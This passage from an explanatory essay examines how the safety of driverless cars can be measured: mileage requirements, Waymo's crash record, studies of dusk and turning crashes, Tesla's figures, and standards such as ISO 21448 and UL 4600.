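The three conditions are not independent. Road crews often close lanes at night, when there is less traffic, which makes the combination more common, but they also postpone some work when it rains, which makes it less common. The illustration gives an idea of the scale, but a company would need its own mileage records to know the real shares.

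Engineers can save a lot of time by seeking out these conditions. At 50 km/h, 1,500 kilometres takes only 30 hours. But if all of that driving were at one two-kilometre site, the car would pass the same cones 750 times, and a car that gets a site right once will usually get it right again. For roadworks, it therefore makes more sense to count sites than kilometres. Showing that a car fails at fewer than 1 in 100 sites takes about 300 different sites without a failure.

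### How often people crash

Human drivers set a demanding standard because they rarely crash. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the recent American average as about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 770,000 kilometres. PilotNet's 500 kilometres is the distance between interventions, not crashes, so the two figures can't be compared directly. But a driverless car that failed every 500 kilometres would match the human crash rate only if no more than about 1 in 1,500 of its failures ended in a reported crash.

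People also crash more in some conditions than in others. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites American figures showing about 18 percent more fatal crashes after dark than in daytime. If a quarter of driving is done in the dark, as in the illustration above, the human rate of fatal crashes per kilometre is about 3.5 times as high after dark. A self-driving car that works mainly at night would look unfairly dangerous compared with the human average for the whole day. It would look better compared with the night-time average, but partly because some of the people on the road at night are drunk or sleepy.

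Deaths are so rare that test driving is of little use for measuring their rate. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

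That is the most favourable case. If the cars caused deaths at the human rate, measuring the rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock also give a test for whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. If the fleet really is 20 percent safer, the test requires about 5 billion miles and still has only about an even chance of detecting the difference. They conclude that companies cannot prove by test-driving alone that their cars are safe enough to release.

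Within days of the report, the safety engineer Peter Bishop proposed getting round this by counting crashes instead of deaths (*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, 2016). Driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from killing anyone. He estimated from RAND's graph that one million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

His number is about right for crashes, but his step from crashes to deaths is weak because it assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of minor and deadly crashes as human drivers. A car that avoids nearly all minor collisions but sometimes fails to see a stopped lorry at highway speed could have a very low crash rate and still have a high death rate.

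A comparison of crash rates also has to use the same definition of a crash for both groups. In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) calculated one crash per 42,017 miles for automated test cars and about one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars. The test cars' rate is about 12 times higher, but California required their operators to report damage of any amount, while ordinary drivers often don't report a scratched bumper to anyone.

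### Waymo's crash record

The strongest real-world evidence avoids most of the weaknesses of a demonstration. *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examines Waymo's driverless operation from 2021 to 2024. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed by a journal. No safety driver was in the car to prevent a crash. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, so Waymo could not choose to leave them out.

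To make the crash counts comparable, the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They classed 159 of the 736 crashes, across all companies, as reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 percent lower (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

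The researchers may have classed too few of Waymo's crashes as reportable. Federal records mention police involvement in 16 percent of the 577 crashes they classed as not reportable. Adding these would increase the reportable total from 159 to about 251. If Waymo's driverless crashes followed the same pattern, its driverless rate would be about 2 crashes per million miles, still half the human rate. This correction is probably too large, because police may also attend a minor crash because the car has no driver.

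Differences in where the cars drove are harder to correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. The human figures for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

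The reduction in injury crashes was even larger, at 81 percent, but about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect of empty cars using crashes from all American driverless operators. Among fairly severe crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their share to 44 percent, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap.

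Insurance claims provide a check with different weaknesses. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study published by Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers, and the reductions were nearly as large when compared with newer cars with driver assistance. It is reassuring that both methods point the same way, because claims don't depend on how a researcher interprets a crash description.

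Neither result shows whether Waymo's driverless cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The IIHS data include no fatal crashes of a driverless Waymo, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. At this human rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show an improvement. Waymo passed that distance during 2025, but the study's record of no fatal crashes ends in 2024.

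These results apply to Waymo's cars, which use lidar, radar and detailed maps, in the cities and on the kinds of roads where they drove. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies don't have to publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Darkness and wet roads in the Waymo data

Teoh and colleagues also sorted the 64 crashes by light and road surface. In 41 percent of them it was dark, compared with 27 percent of the human crashes. It would be easy to conclude that Waymo's cars have trouble in the dark, but they may simply do more of their driving then. The study has no mileage by light, and the answer depends on it:

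| Share of driving in darkness | Waymo's crash rate in darkness | Waymo's crash rate in light |
|---|---|---|
| Same for Waymo and humans | 52% below the human rate | 74% below |
| 50% for Waymo, 25% for humans | 76% below | 60% below |

The shares in the table are assumptions, and whether darkness appears to be Waymo's weaker or stronger condition depends on them. Still, Waymo's cars probably crash less often in the dark than people do. Their crash rate in the dark could equal the human rate only if the share of their driving done in the dark were less than half the human share, which would be surprising for a taxi service.

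Two of the 64 crashes, or 3 percent, happened on wet roads, compared with 5 percent of the human crashes. Chance has a large effect on such a small count, since a true average anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 crashes would be compatible with seeing two. An operator can also take its cars off the road during the worst storms, so its wet miles may be easier than a human driver's. The study has no category for fog, glare or construction zones.

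### Dusk and turning

A widely cited result appears to show that automated vehicles have a serious weakness in poor light. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 automated-vehicle crashes in California with five human-driver crashes that happened in the same or similar places, on the same type of road and at similar times. The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95 percent interval 2.55 to 10.79), 1.99 for turning and 0.335 for rain.

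Abdel-Aty and Ding say automated vehicles have more crashes than human drivers at dawn and dusk, but their odds ratio does not show this because it compares crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven. For example, over the same distance human drivers might have 100 crashes, 5 of them at dusk, while automated cars have 20, 4 of them at dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dusk are 5/95 for the humans and 4/16 for the automated cars, so the odds ratio is 4.75. The automated cars still had fewer crashes at dusk, though their advantage was smaller then than at other times.

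The finding about dusk is also fragile, because it reverses in the full dataset, which includes cars with driver assistance. There, 3.5 percent of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, against 4.9 percent of the human drivers' crashes. The result for rain reverses too, with 11 percent for automated vehicles and 5 percent for human drivers. Leaving out driver assistance and matching the crashes could both have contributed to these reversals. Matching on the time of day makes dusk especially hard to study, because two crashes at six in the evening in the same place will differ in light mainly if they happened in different seasons, or if the reports described the light differently.

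Some of the crashes don't reflect automated driving. In the full dataset, a person was driving the automated vehicle in 72 percent of the cases where it hit a conventional car from behind. Teoh and colleagues counted dawn and dusk as light, so their results don't help answer the question about dusk. Poor light at dusk is reasonable to investigate, especially as low sun can dazzle a camera, but it is not yet a proven weakness of driverless cars.

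Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large. This does not contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding, because Jang counted these crashes whichever vehicle was turning and included only driverless operation. The result is open to some doubt, because Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from operators' written descriptions. The model's overall accuracy on crash type was 74 percent, and there was no direct way to check its accuracy on this type.

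### What Tesla's figures allow

Tesla publishes the average distance its customers drive between crashes while using driver assistance. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures the car and the supervising driver together. If the car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 kilometres and the driver corrects 999 of every 1,000 mistakes, there will be one crash every million kilometres, which is better than the American average for human drivers. Without the driver, the same car could crash every 1,000 kilometres.

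The figure is still relevant to driver assistance, because customers supervise the car. A fair comparison would need human drivers in similar cars, on similar roads and in similar weather. People use driver assistance more on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and they may switch it off when conditions become difficult.

Federal records can't fill the gap, because the crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to report mileage. The order also covers driver assistance, as Espeland (2026) explains in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified further deaths from these filings and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records. Autopilot is Tesla's older driver-assistance system.

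A redacted report can show that a crash happened with the system reportedly switched on, so it adds to a minimum count of known crashes. But without the description, outsiders can't tell whether fog or glare was involved, or whether the system or the driver made the mistake. Even a complete count would not give a crash rate without the mileage.

### Evidence other than mileage

If proving reliability by mileage takes billions of miles, requiring that proof before release would keep every driverless car off the road, including ones that would save lives. Developers and regulators therefore also rely on other kinds of evidence.

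Scenario tests, in simulation or on a test track, are the most direct way to deal with rare conditions such as a closed lane at night in the rain. To turn the results into a failure rate, engineers also need to know how often cars meet each situation:

failures per km = encounters per km × probability of failure per encounter

A car that meets a closed lane every 500 kilometres and misreads 1 in 100 will fail this way once every 50,000 kilometres. Adding up the failure rates for all the test scenarios would give the total failure rate only if the list of scenarios were complete and the staged versions resembled the real ones. No list is complete, and the missing situations are likely to be the ones that nobody prepared the car for.

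Simulating ordinary traffic avoids the need for a list of situations to test. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 test runs of Autoware, a free self-driving system, in simulated traffic designed to behave naturally. Autoware crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. It received the exact positions of all surrounding objects, so the test measured only its planning, not whether it could detect a lorry in fog. The method could replace many early road miles, especially for finding faults, but the crash rate is only as realistic as the simulated traffic and sensors.

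Some evidence about reliability can come only from real use, and staged release limits the harm while the company collects it. After one million miles without a serious crash, the 95 percent upper confidence limit is still three serious crashes per million miles. At that rate, a large fleet would have an average of 30 serious crashes over the next ten million miles, whereas a stage of 100,000 miles would have 0.3. A company can use staged release instead of proving safety in advance, but the early stages provide little evidence about conditions it has postponed. Waymo's 50 million miles in the IIHS study included no freeways, so they could not have shown how its cars would respond to closed freeway lanes.

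ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a working camera that can't see through fog. Under it, engineers reduce the known dangerous situations, by improving the car or restricting where it drives, and search for unknown ones. This suits learned driving, since a network that mistakenly steers by a fence has no broken part. But engineers who find no new dangers can't be sure that none remain.

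UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case can greatly reduce the testing needed by combining separate protections. For example, if a car misses 1 closed lane in 100, and a second, independent check also misses 1 in 100, both will miss only 1 closure in 10,000. Engineers can support each 1-in-100 claim with about 300 failure-free tests, whereas testing the combined claim directly would take about 30,000.

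The saving depends on the two protections being independent. If the first misses 1 closure in 100, and fog impairs both so that the second misses half of those, they will fail together at 1 closure in 200. A safety case states this assumption, so a reviewer can challenge it and ask for a test of both protections in fog. It can't replace that test, and it may omit a hazard.

In many countries an outside authority also has to approve a car before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on motorways and similar roads, with a driver who must take over when alerted. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety documents, and the car has to pass tests on a track and on public roads. UN regulators have also drawn up broader rules for automated driving, which combine a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring after release. In the United States,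 by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly through investigations and recalls.

Passing an approval test once is weak evidence of reliability, as with the Chinese tests of driver assistance, so approval can't replace monitoring after release. Monitoring requires mileage data as well as crash reports. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, by location and by whether anyone was supervising the car. To calculate failure rates in rain and darkness, regulators would also need mileage by weather and light.
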